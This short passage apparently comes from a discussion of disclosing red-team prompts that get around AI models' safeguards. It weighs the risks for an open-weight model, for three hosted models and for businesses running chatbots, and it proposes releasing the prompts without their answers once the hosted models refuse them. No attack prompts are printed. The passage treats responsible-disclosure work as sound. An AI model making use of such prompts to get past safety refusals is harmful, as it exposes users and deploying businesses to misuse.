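The open-weight model complicates this plan because withholding the prompts does little to prevent misuse of downloaded copies. Withholding them still protects businesses that run the model as a chatbot, and it keeps attackers from using the prompts against the three hosted models, where they are most useful. The owner could release the prompts without the answers once the hosted models reliably refuse both the prompts and their reworded versions, and those businesses have had time to update.
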